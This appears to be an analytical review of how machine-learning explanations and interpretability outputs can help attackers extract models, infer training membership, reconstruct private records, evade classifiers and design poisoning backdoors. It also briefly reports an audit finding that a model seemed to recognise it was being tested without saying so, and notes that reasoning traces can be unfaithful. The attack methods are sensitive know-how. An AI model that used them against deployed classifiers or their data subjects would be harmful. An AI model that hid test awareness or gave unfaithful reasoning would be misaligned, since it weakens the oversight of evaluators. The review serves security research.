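# Explanations as an attack surface: what publishing interpretability outputs can give away

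## What explanations and interpretability outputs contain

In machine learning, an explanation is any output that shows people why a model made a particular prediction, or how it decides in general. A bank might send one to an applicant along with a refusal, and a software company might publish a diagram of what happens inside its chatbot. Explanations make automated decisions easier to understand, check and challenge. They also reveal more about a model than its decisions do, and security researchers have used this extra information to get around models, copy them and recover personal data. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of the copying and privacy attacks, covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Much of this research concerns small classifiers, but the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now produce a rather different kind of explanation.

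### A loan scorer and three explanations of it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose a bank's entire model is one line:

f = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 1

The input features are income (a) and debt (b), both in units of £20,000, and years in the current job (c). The bank refuses the loan when f is below zero. The inputs at which f is zero form the decision boundary between the two decisions. For this scorer the boundary is a flat plane through the space of possible applicants, but in a neural network it is usually a curved surface in far more dimensions. The multipliers 2, −3 and 0.5 are the model's weights. A real bank would fit them to records of past loans, its training data, and would probably keep them private.

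An applicant earns £20,000, owes £20,000 and has held the same job for two years, which makes the input (1, 1, 2). The score is 2 − 3 + 1 − 1 = −1, and the bank refuses. A bare refusal tells the applicant only which side of the boundary the application fell on. The bank could add any of three explanations:

| | Income (a) | Debt (b) | Years in job (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
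| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Attribution, zero baseline | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | about 1.15 | about 0.77 | about 2.04 |

The gradient explanation lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. In the bank's formula, f rises by two for every unit of income and falls by three for every unit of debt. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed such lists for single predictions, using the gradient of the model's probability for a class. The sign of an entry shows which way an increase in the feature pushes the prediction, and the size shows how strongly. For the bank's formula, the gradient is the same for every applicant and equals the list of weights, which anyone trying to copy the formula would want. In a neural network, the gradient varies between inputs, so each one describes the model only near a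 single input. For an image classifier, the gradient has one entry per pixel, and developers usually display it as a heat map, or saliency map.

A feature attribution measures how much each feature contributed to the score, compared with a baseline, or reference input. With a baseline of zero, each contribution is the weight times the value, which gives 2, −3 and 1. Attributions of this sort add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Here they sum to zero because the refused applicant and an empty application, (0, 0, 0), both score −1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property completeness. Its method, integrated gradients, satisfies completeness for neural networks by accumulating the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

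The choice of baseline can change whether a feature counts for or against the applicant. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its average customer, at (1.5, 0.5, 2), who scores 1.5. The contributions become −1, −1.5 and 0, and income now counts against the applicant instead of in their favour. SHAP, one of the two best-known attribution methods, makes this kind of comparison. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. A SHAP explanation of one person's refusal therefore depends a little on other people's data.

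When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are considered. SHAP handles this with the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected score, and averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature whose effect grows from one model to another does not lose credit.

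The other well-known method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains a single prediction from any classifier by fitting a simple model around that prediction. For an email filter, LIME deletes various sets of words from the message, collects the filter's score for each altered version, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. LIME requires only the ability to query the model, without access to its internals.

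The last row of the table is a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions, using the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have succeeded on £45,000. For the toy scorer, the shortest route to the boundary runs along the gradient. The squared weights sum to 13.25, so adding 1/13.25 of the gradient to the applicant's inputs, or about (0.15, −0.23, 0.04), raises the score from −1 to zero. The applicant would therefore have to earn £23,000, owe £15,500 and stay in the job two weeks longer.

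Which change is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and the nearest change may not be the most useful. The applicant could also reach the boundary with an income of £30,000 and no other change, or by waiting until they have been in the job for four years. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. They also stress that a counterfactual describes the external facts a decision depends on, not the model's internal logic. An organisation can therefore issue one without explaining how the model works, but the counterfactual still discloses a point at or near the decision boundary.

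### Training records and summary models

Some explanations identify the training data behind a prediction rather than the parts of the input that mattered. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to find the training records most responsible for a given prediction. An influence function estimates how the model's parameters would shift if one record counted slightly more in training, and then how that shift would alter the prediction. Developers can use this to estimate the effect of leaving a record out without retraining the model. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the score so that a positive value means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the record. For the bank, the result would be a ranking of former borrowers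 by how much their records influenced today's refusal. The validity of these estimates for large language models is disputed. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, note that the theory relies on assumptions, such as convexity, that these models rarely satisfy.

An organisation can also explain a whole complex model by fitting a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to its outputs and releasing the simple model as a summary. A gradient or a counterfactual concerns one input, whereas the simple model approximates the complex model's decision logic across all inputs. Readers can also keep the simple model after the organisation stops answering queries.

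Oksuz and colleagues cover all these cases with one expression, e(x) = φ(f, x; R), where the explanation e depends on the model f, the input x and any other resources R that the explanation method uses. R may include training examples, a background dataset like the one SHAP averages over, or the model's gradients. An organisation may have reason to protect each of f, x and R.

### What developers produce for large language models

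Gradients, attributions and influence scores can also be computed for language models, where the inputs are words instead of income and debt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) contrasts these older methods, which relate inputs to outputs, with newer ones that try to reconstruct the computation in between. The broader term "interpretability output" covers anything derived from a model's internal workings or written reasoning and shown to people, from raw numbers to a chart in a report.

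Token probabilities are the outputs closest to the text a user normally sees. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A service that returns these probabilities shows users the rejected tokens as well as the chosen one.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Each layer produces a long list of them for each token. People can't interpret these lists directly, so researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word. Sawant and Krejčí caution that finding the information does not show that the model uses it.

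A single activation rarely matches a single concept, because a network represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore build feature dictionaries, which are learned lists of directions in the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list, then reconstructs the activations from those entries. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The entries are also called features, so the term "internal feature" helps distinguish an entry such as "discussion of basketball" from an input feature such as income. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts the output of a block of the network from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840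 internal features per layer.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that drove one particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) draws it with nodes for the words of the prompt, the active internal features, the candidate outputs, and whatever the learned set of features does not capture. Each arrow's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to internal features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to the output. A full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, but it still often leaves hundreds of nodes.

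These graphs depict a stand-in for the model, in which the researchers replace parts of the network with transcoders. The largest stand-in for their 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of varied prompts. For any single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the stand-in may still use different mechanisms to produce them. The method also leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Grouping and naming the nodes in a published graph requires further judgement. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model for this task. On two-step questions about capitals, it identified a group of nodes for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

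The most readable outputs don't use dictionaries. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. The training questions cover the text that came before or after, and the contents of the system prompt, which is an operator's standing instructions to a chatbot. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of models. One turns activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The descriptions can mention user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the conversation implies.

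These descriptions can also be false. When the model reads a passage about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such inventions does not fall with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) relays a finding that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarise the model's input. If so, a reader learns at least as much about the conversation as about how the model handled it, though the account of the conversation is loose and partly invented.

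A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, and people can read it without special tools. But the model generates this text in the same way as any other, so it may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares traces with attribution graphs to look for mismatches.

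### Who receives explanations, and why

Wachter and colleagues focused on the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or learn what to change before applying again. A counterfactual or a few attributions are often enough for these purposes.

Developers have full access to their systems and want explanations that help them find faults. Koh and Liang used influence functions to detect errors in datasets. When an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

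Auditors, inside or outside the company, examine a model on behalf of others. They used the same descriptions to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested without writing so. The public receives whatever developers choose to publish, which now includes tools as well as findings. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released tools for producing attribution graphs on popular models with downloadable parameters.

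In 2017, Wachter and colleagues listed reasons organisations were already reluctant to give explanations: explanations might disclose trade secrets, infringe other people's privacy, or let applicants game the system. Security researchers call the last of these evasion, which means changing an input so that a classifier misjudges it. The trade secret worry corresponds to model extraction, which means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, from its outputs. The privacy worry covers two attacks. Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, and model inversion is reconstructing all or part of a private record from a model's outputs. Usage of "model inversion" varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards agency NIST, lists data reconstruction and the inference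 of single sensitive attributes as separate attacks, while Oksuz and colleagues treat attribute inference as partial inversion.

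## What an explanation adds to what an attacker already has

An attacker who obtains an explanation has usually obtained the prediction too, and may already hold records similar to the ones the model learned from. Some attacks succeed with those alone. The cost of publishing the explanation is the extra success it makes possible, which Oksuz and colleagues call marginal leakage and define as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

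M measures how well the attack A does with the resources listed after the bar. The prediction output, o, may be just a decision or a full set of probabilities, and e is the explanation. K is whatever else the attacker has, such as similar records or knowledge of the model type. Q is the number of queries the attacker can send. The two sides of the subtraction differ only in e.

The choice of M depends on what the attacker wants. For copying a model, M can be fidelity (the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree) after a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries saved in reaching a given fidelity. For membership inference, Oksuz and colleagues recommend the share of training records that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small fixed share of other records, such as one in a thousand. Average accuracy can mislead because an attack that identifies 1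 percent of the records with certainty and guesses the rest looks harmless by that measure. For reconstructing a record, M is usually an error, so the order of subtraction is reversed.

For the bank's loan scorer, f = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 1, the marginal leakage from an explanation depends heavily on o and Q. If the bank tells each applicant their score, an attacker can solve for the formula's four unknown numbers using the scores of almost any four applications, without an explanation. If the bank also provides a gradient, one application is enough. The gradient's marginal leakage is therefore large for an attacker limited to one query and zero for an attacker allowed four. If the bank returns only "approve" or "refuse", four answers leave a huge range of possible formulas, so the gradient adds far more.

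Queries are also harder to count than the formula suggests. A single request for a LIME or SHAP explanation can make the service run its model many times, and one gradient for an image contains a number for every pixel. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report how many requests the attacker makes and, where possible, how many model runs those requests cause.

### Success with explanations and success because of them

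Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, including 13 on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on model inversion, with one study counted under both of the first two. They began with papers they had already gathered, checked these against earlier surveys, and searched for missing work up to 2 August 2026. They included a study only if it used an explanation to carry out one of these three kinds of attack and described the attacker's access clearly enough to classify. They excluded evasion attacks and attacks that rely on predictions alone. The review is a structured comparison and does not cover every study, and most of its evidence concerns tabular data and images.

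Many of these studies changed more than the explanation. A new attack may also have a better way of choosing queries, a stronger copying method or more data to start from, and any of these could account for its success. For example, *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) presents a new extraction attack that starts from a few sample records and asks the service to classify and explain each one. The attack then alters the features that the explanation ranks highest, submits the altered records, and trains a copy on all the answers.

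None of the following comparisons shows how AUTOLYCUS would have done with the same procedure but no explanations. On a small dataset of iris flowers, it reproduced a decision tree's behaviour on the test records with 10 queries. Two earlier attacks, neither of which used explanations, needed 246 and 361 queries for the same kind of tree. Both figures came from other researchers' work. The 246-query attack also worked in a completely different way and aimed to recover the tree exactly. The third baseline was a copy trained on the starting records without any queries.

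The same problem affects research on evasion. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found new methods that had beaten older ones only because the older ones had less access. When they gave one older attack the same access and adapted it to use that access, the claimed advantage disappeared. They also found that attacks using the scores for a model's top few classes did worse than the best attacks using only its final label, even after they improved the score-based attacks. More information cannot make the best possible attack weaker, so the gap probably reflects how much work researchers have put into each setting.

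Results from matched comparisons vary. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) reports a membership inference attack on a model trained on recordings of brain activity. The attack was 58 percent accurate without counterfactuals and 77 percent accurate with them. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding explanations to an established attack on image classifiers made almost no difference. On one standard set of photographs, the attack identified 0.5 percent of the training images from the model's outputs alone, while wrongly flagging one in a thousand images that were not in the training set. With each of seven kinds of explanation added, it identified between 0.3 and 0.6 percent.

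A measurement of marginal leakage applies only to the attack that produced it, and a later attack may get more out of the same explanation. After that near-zero result, Liu and colleagues built a much stronger attack that used the explanations differently, although part of its improvement came from a new way of querying the model.

### Five ways an explanation reaches an attacker

The formula doesn't specify how the attacker gets e. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways, the simplest of which is to request it. In AUTOLYCUS, the attacker is an ordinary user who sends a record and receives a prediction with an explanation. An organisation can close this route by no longer returning explanations.

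Withholding explanations does not fully stop an attacker who can approximate them. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a model that classifies emotions in photographs of faces, and tried to reconstruct each face well enough to identify the person. When the model returned no explanations, they trained a substitute model on their own photographs and generated explanations from it. They then trained another model to estimate the missing explanation from the target's prediction, and used that estimate in the reconstruction. In their tests, this raised the rate of correct identification to as much as 2.15 times the rate from predictions alone. With the target's own explanations, the increase was up to 33-fold, though from a very low base, because a handful of emotion scores contains little information about a person's identity.

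The attacker can already work out everything in a derived explanation from o, K and Q. The 2.15-fold gain therefore comes from making better use of the predictions, not from leakage through an explanation, since the service never released one.

Explanations can also reach an attacker second-hand. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) describes a loan customer whose explanation report lists only the Shapley values, without the income and other details behind them. The customer might post the report on social media, or the lender might pass it to another company for analysis. The attacker first sends made-up applications to the same service to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then uses that relationship to infer the private details from the customer's report. In tests on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, about 100 queries were enough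 to recover many of the details approximately.

Some explanations are available only to people with privileged access to the model and its training. Cohen and Giryes, in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (2022), identified training images by estimating how strongly each image influenced the model's treatment of that same image. A member of the public using a prediction service could not calculate this, but a developer debugging the model could. The study is evidence about what insiders, or auditors with comparable access, could learn.

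The fifth path is releasing a whole explanatory model, such as a decision tree that summarises a more complex classifier. *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) reports that such a summary can reveal more about who was in the training data than the classifier it explains does. One reason is that building the tree may use the training records again, so the tree can itself overfit them.

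### What "black-box" leaves out

Researchers usually call an attack "white-box" if the attacker can see the model's parameters and "black-box" if not. Suya and colleagues found that "black-box" covers very different situations. Some attackers can send queries and adjust to the answers, while others get a single attempt. Some receive every class's score and others only a label. Their starting data ranges from almost nothing to something close to the training set.

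When services return explanations, the term "black-box" covers an even wider range of attacks. If the bank kept its formula secret but returned a gradient with every refusal, an attack on the scorer would count as black-box, even though the gradient lists the weights. Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the service discloses. They describe each attack by its goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how the attacker gets the explanation, the data the attacker holds and the number of queries. Two results are comparable only if they match on the items that matter for the goal.

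They also ask researchers to identify the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject it describes, and the adversary. An applicant who uses the reasons for a refusal to game the next application is all three. In membership inference, the adversary is often the caller but submits somebody else's record. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, a customer requests a report about themselves, and a stranger exploits it later. Checking callers' identities would not prevent this, because the customer was entitled to the report.

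### Taking one attack apart

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from the original evaluation of AUTOLYCUS. They used six public datasets and five model families: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained the target model on ten different splits of the data and gave every version of the attack the same starting records and query limit. The limit was 1,000 for five of the datasets and 100 for the smallest.

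AUTOLYCUS uses an explanation's ranking of features to choose which ones to alter, and LIME explanations also supply values to move them towards. For tables of data, LIME divides each numerical feature into bins and reports the bin that the input falls into. An explanation for a loan applicant might show, for instance, that an income between £18,000 and £31,000 counted against them. The attack uses the edges of that bin, which SHAP does not report, to choose the next records to submit.

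Magara and colleagues first replaced the ranking with a random choice of features, which should have lowered fidelity if the ranking were useful. On average, the SHAP ranking did 0.16 percentage points worse than the random choice and the LIME ranking 0.64 points worse, both within the margin of error. Individual cases showed large effects in both directions. On a dataset of mushrooms, SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for copies of decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 points for copies of logistic regression.

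The bin edges made a clearer difference, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points for logistic regression on a dataset that matches growing conditions to 17 crops. But by default, LIME places the edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they would be the same for any model. An attacker with similar records can calculate them without querying the service.

Edges calculated from the attacker's own data worked as well as the service's. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the service's edges were 0.7 points worse on average. For the crop model, even edges calculated from one record of each crop produced a gain of 40.7 points, against 40.9 with the service's edges. The service's edges had a consistent advantage, averaging 5.4 points, only when Magara and colleagues removed most of the classes from the attacker's data, leaving, for example, six of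 the 17 crops.

They then compared complete attacks, including CUTPURSE, a new one that calculates its own edges and adds better ways of choosing queries. The figures are average fidelity in percent:

| Attack | Crop data, logistic regression | All 30 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only, no bin edges | 38.9 | 68.8 |
| Service's ranking, bin edges withheld | 39.5 | 69.6 |
| Service's ranking and bin edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 80.4 | 76.3 |
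| Attacker's own bin edges, no explanations | 82.3 | 76.8 |
| CUTPURSE, no explanations | 91.6 | 80.1 |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives a marginal leakage of 7.5 points on average, and more than 41 for the crop model. But the attacker in the first row doesn't use the quartiles of its own data, which were already part of K. Once the attacker uses them, as in the fourth row, the explanations add nothing on average. The baseline in the formula therefore has to be an attacker who makes good use of K, or the subtraction will count information the attacker already had as leakage from the explanation. Withholding the bin edges would also make AUTOLYCUS much less effective on the crop data without protecting the model from an attacker who adapts.

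Magara and colleagues say their results do not show that explanations are harmless in general, and they do not extend their conclusions to neural networks, data with very many features, or other kinds of explanation. They tested the default settings of LIME and SHAP on classifiers for tabular data. Their attackers had records from the same domain, received class probabilities as well as labels, and knew which family of model to train as the copy. CUTPURSE also did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with only categorical features, where quartiles have no real meaning. The experiment tested the rankings only as a way to choose features, so the sizes of the attributions might still help an attacker in some other way.

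The last of these limits matters most for gradients and counterfactuals. Unlike quartiles, which describe the data, these depend on the model, so an attacker who isn't given them would have to query the model to approximate them. Magara and colleagues leave open which explanation outputs an adaptive attacker could not replace.

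## Using explanations to evade a classifier

The bank's counterfactual gives a refused applicant a set of figures that the bank would have accepted. The applicant can work towards those figures or falsely report them on a new form. The model receives the same numbers either way, so it can't distinguish an honest application from a false one.

### Recourse, gaming and adversarial examples

Suppose the refused applicant can change only the debt entry. With income at 1 and years in the job at 2, the bank's score is 2 − 3b, which reaches zero when debt is two-thirds of a unit, or about £13,300. The bank can tell the applicant that £6,700 less debt would have secured the loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. Paying off £6,700 would be honest recourse, because it improves both the applicant's circumstances and the bank's chances of being repaid. The applicant could instead game the bank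 by leaving a £6,700 loan off the form, which lowers the recorded debt without changing their ability to repay.

An adversarial example is an input, close to a real one, that the model gets wrong. The usual search for one has the same form as the usual search for a counterfactual. Both look for an input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

The first term is the distance from the original input x, and the second is the gap between the model's output and the desired output y. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

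Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ by definition. A counterfactual must be the closest input that gets a different decision, whether or not that decision is correct. An adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker's purpose, but the model must misclassify it. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He illustrates the difference with a loan applicant who learns that she would have succeeded with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer loan. She could also trick the system by falsely claiming two more pets, if the model happens to reward pets and the bank doesn't check.

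In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the inputs mean to people. People can understand a change in salary as a reason for a decision, but not a change to thousands of pixels. Freiesleben replies that the type of input can't distinguish the two, because researchers have built adversarial examples from ordinary tabular features and meaningful counterfactuals from images. In practice, the methods overlap a good deal. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent, and derived limits on how much their results can differ when those conditions don't hold.

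Dishonesty and misclassification also do not always occur together. An applicant who hides a debt but would have repaid the loan anyway has gamed the bank, but the approval is correct, so the false application is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. A harder case is an applicant who borrows £6,700 from a relative to clear a credit card. The applicant has done what the counterfactual suggested, and every entry on the form is true if it asks only about commercial debt, but they owe as much as before. Whether this counts as recourse or gaming depends on whether owing the money to a relative instead makes default less likely, and the bank's model has no data on that.

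A counterfactual explanation is more dangerous when the features it mentions are easier to fake. A bank that checks payslips and credit files risks little by telling applicants what income or debt level they need, but it risks more by revealing that an entry it doesn't check affects the decision.

### Why explanations make evasion cheaper

Explanations can show someone trying to evade a classifier what to change, in which direction and by how much. From the loan scorer's gradient of 2, −3 and 0.5, an applicant with a score of −1 can work out that they could reach zero by understating debt by £6,700, overstating income by £10,000 or adding two years to their time in the job. They can then choose the lie that is easiest to sustain. Without the gradient or a counterfactual, they would have to submit trial applications until the decision changed, and repeated, slightly different applications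 from one person would probably attract attention.

The savings are much larger when the input has many features. An attacker who cannot see inside an image classifier can estimate its gradient by submitting slightly altered copies of an image and averaging the responses. Each copy tests one random direction, and in a space with many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly useless. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, work out the variance of such an estimate as

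(n + 1)‖∇f‖² / B

where n is the number of input features, B is the number of random directions tested, and ‖∇f‖ is the length of the true gradient. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so the attacker needs a very large B to get a reliable estimate.

An explanation that resembles the gradient gives the attacker a good starting direction. Relying on it more heavily reduces the variance of the attacker's gradient estimate but introduces a bias proportional to 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient. The bias is zero when the two point the same way. If they differ, the attacker makes fast progress at first and then stalls, or does worse than with no explanation.

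### Experiments on images and malware

Quan and colleagues tested this on a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with 100 images that it had classified correctly. In the stricter of two settings, the attacker received only the model's top label and had to make it assign a particular wrong label without visibly changing the image. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks after a given number of queries:

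| What the attacker had | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1.7 | 5.1 | 18.6 |
| Label and the attacker's own substitute models | 1.7 | 6.8 | 39.0 |
| Label and gradient | 61.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Label and SmoothGrad | 68.8 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Label and integrated gradients | 23.8 | 57.6 | 76.3 |
| Label and gradient without signs | 1.7 | 8.5 | 55.9 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. The second row shows an earlier attack that takes its gradients from other image models. It is the fairest baseline at 8,000 queries, because an attacker can often obtain such models without help from the service. Using the gradient raised the success rate from this baseline's 39 percent to 100 percent.

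The last row covers heat maps that show how strongly each pixel matters but omit the sign, which indicates whether making the pixel brighter would help or hurt the prediction. Many maps leave it out for the sake of appearance. Dropping the signs removed nearly all of the attacker's advantage at 4,000 queries, but much of it had returned by 8,000, so this only delays an attacker.

Other explanations helped less. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, and guided backpropagation, which filters the gradient to make cleaner pictures, made the attack worse when Quan and colleagues used them directly as a guide to the gradient. LIME improved it only slightly. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation became useful once the attacker used them to train a surrogate of the target and planned the attack on the surrogate. This cut queries by a factor of two to three when the target also returned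 its probabilities.

When the service returned probabilities, the attacker only had to cause an error of any kind, but with a smaller change to the image. After 4,000 queries, the success rate was 10 percent without explanations and 76.7 percent with the gradient. SmoothGrad, used directly, stopped improving at 26.7 percent, as the bias formula would predict.

These comparisons are matched, so they are better evidence of marginal leakage than most research on evasion. But they assume a service that will explain thousands of near-identical images to the same user. A person who receives a single explanation with a single decision has far less information to use, unless the model is as simple as the loan scorer.

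In *EG-Booster* (2021), Amich and Eshete added SHAP explanations to seven existing attacks on image classifiers, changing pixels that supported the correct label and restoring pixels that did not. Success rates rose by an average of 28.8 percentage points on a classifier of handwritten digits, 6.2 points on a classifier of small colour photographs, and 5.4 points on a similar classifier trained to resist attack. Most of the gain came from weak attacks. On the digit classifier, the success rate of a simple one-step attack rose from 28.2 to 89.7 percent, while that of the strongest attack rose from 99.8 to 99.9 percent.

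Amich and Eshete designed EG-Booster for developers to test their own models, using explanations that they compute and don't release. Four of the seven attacks also assume full access to the model, and anyone with that access can calculate SHAP values themselves, so the improvement in those attacks is weak evidence about the effect of publishing explanations. The earlier *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) found that guiding attacks with explanations lowered the accuracy of the attacked models by a further 13.4 percent on average. Some of the changes still pushed in the wrong direction because LIME and SHAP had misjudged the features.

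Attackers have more reason to want a ranking of features when targeting malware detectors than when targeting image classifiers. Almost any change to a pixel leaves a valid image, but a careless change to a program can stop it from running. Each extra change may also make the file look unusual, so an attacker wants to alter as few features as possible. In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations could identify which features to alter. The target classifier had 2,381 features and was correct on 97.6 percent of test files. It returned only a verdict of malicious or benign, with no explanation.

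Their attacker trained a separate neural network for the same task, explained that network's decisions, and assumed that the features it relied on would also matter to the target. The assumption held up well. Even when the two models had different training files and shared only part of their features, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.93 on a measure that gives most weight to the top places. The table shows the percentage of detected malware that then passed as harmless:

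| What the attacker's model shared with the target | Features ranked by SHAP | Features ranked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and all features | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| All features | 35.1 | 11.5 |
| Some features | 34.4 | 0.1 |

Three other explanation methods gave almost the same results as SHAP. The explanations barely helped a well-informed attacker but accounted for nearly all of a poorly informed attacker's success. However, random choice is a weak baseline. An earlier trial-and-error attack on the same classifier is a closer comparison, and it succeeded less than a quarter of the time. But it altered files differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations either.

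For an organisation deciding what to publish, it matters more that the target gave out no explanations. The attacker derived them from its own model, so withholding the target's explanations would have made no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people who advocate more interpretable classifiers should consider the added vulnerability. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that explanations are useful to attackers. It doesn't measure how much more an attacker would gain from the target's own explanations.

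Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac studied a service that does release explanations, in this case counterfactuals for security classifiers. They presented the work at the Signal Processing Society's 2023 webinar *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity*. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker who received counterfactuals along with predictions built more accurate copies of the target than one who received only predictions. The targets included neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, the type of model that Rosenberg and colleagues attacked. An accurate copy would let an attacker test changes privately before sending anything to the real detector, but the copy's accuracy doesn't measure how often those changes would evade the detector.

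### Poisoned training data and manipulated explanations

Explanations can also help someone corrupt a classifier before anyone uses it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data. If the attack creates a backdoor, the trained model misclassifies inputs that contain a particular pattern but otherwise behaves normally. In 2021, Giorgio Severi and three colleagues studied this threat to malware detectors, using explanations to help design the pattern.

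Northeastern University's lecture slides, *Poisoning static malware classification*, show how attackers can reach the training data. Programs are so numerous and varied that security companies collect examples from crowdsourced feeds, to which outsiders can contribute. Unlike evasion, which requires only an input to a finished model, poisoning requires a way into the training data. Giving explanations only to customers would therefore do little to stop an attacker who already contributes training files. Companies would have to check where those files come from.

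Other attacks target the explanation itself. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) examines attacks on security tools that distort the explanation an analyst sees. One kind, known as fairwashing, makes a biased model appear fair. These attacks make explanations less useful to their intended readers, but they don't depend on information the explanation reveals.

### Scores in email headers and security logs

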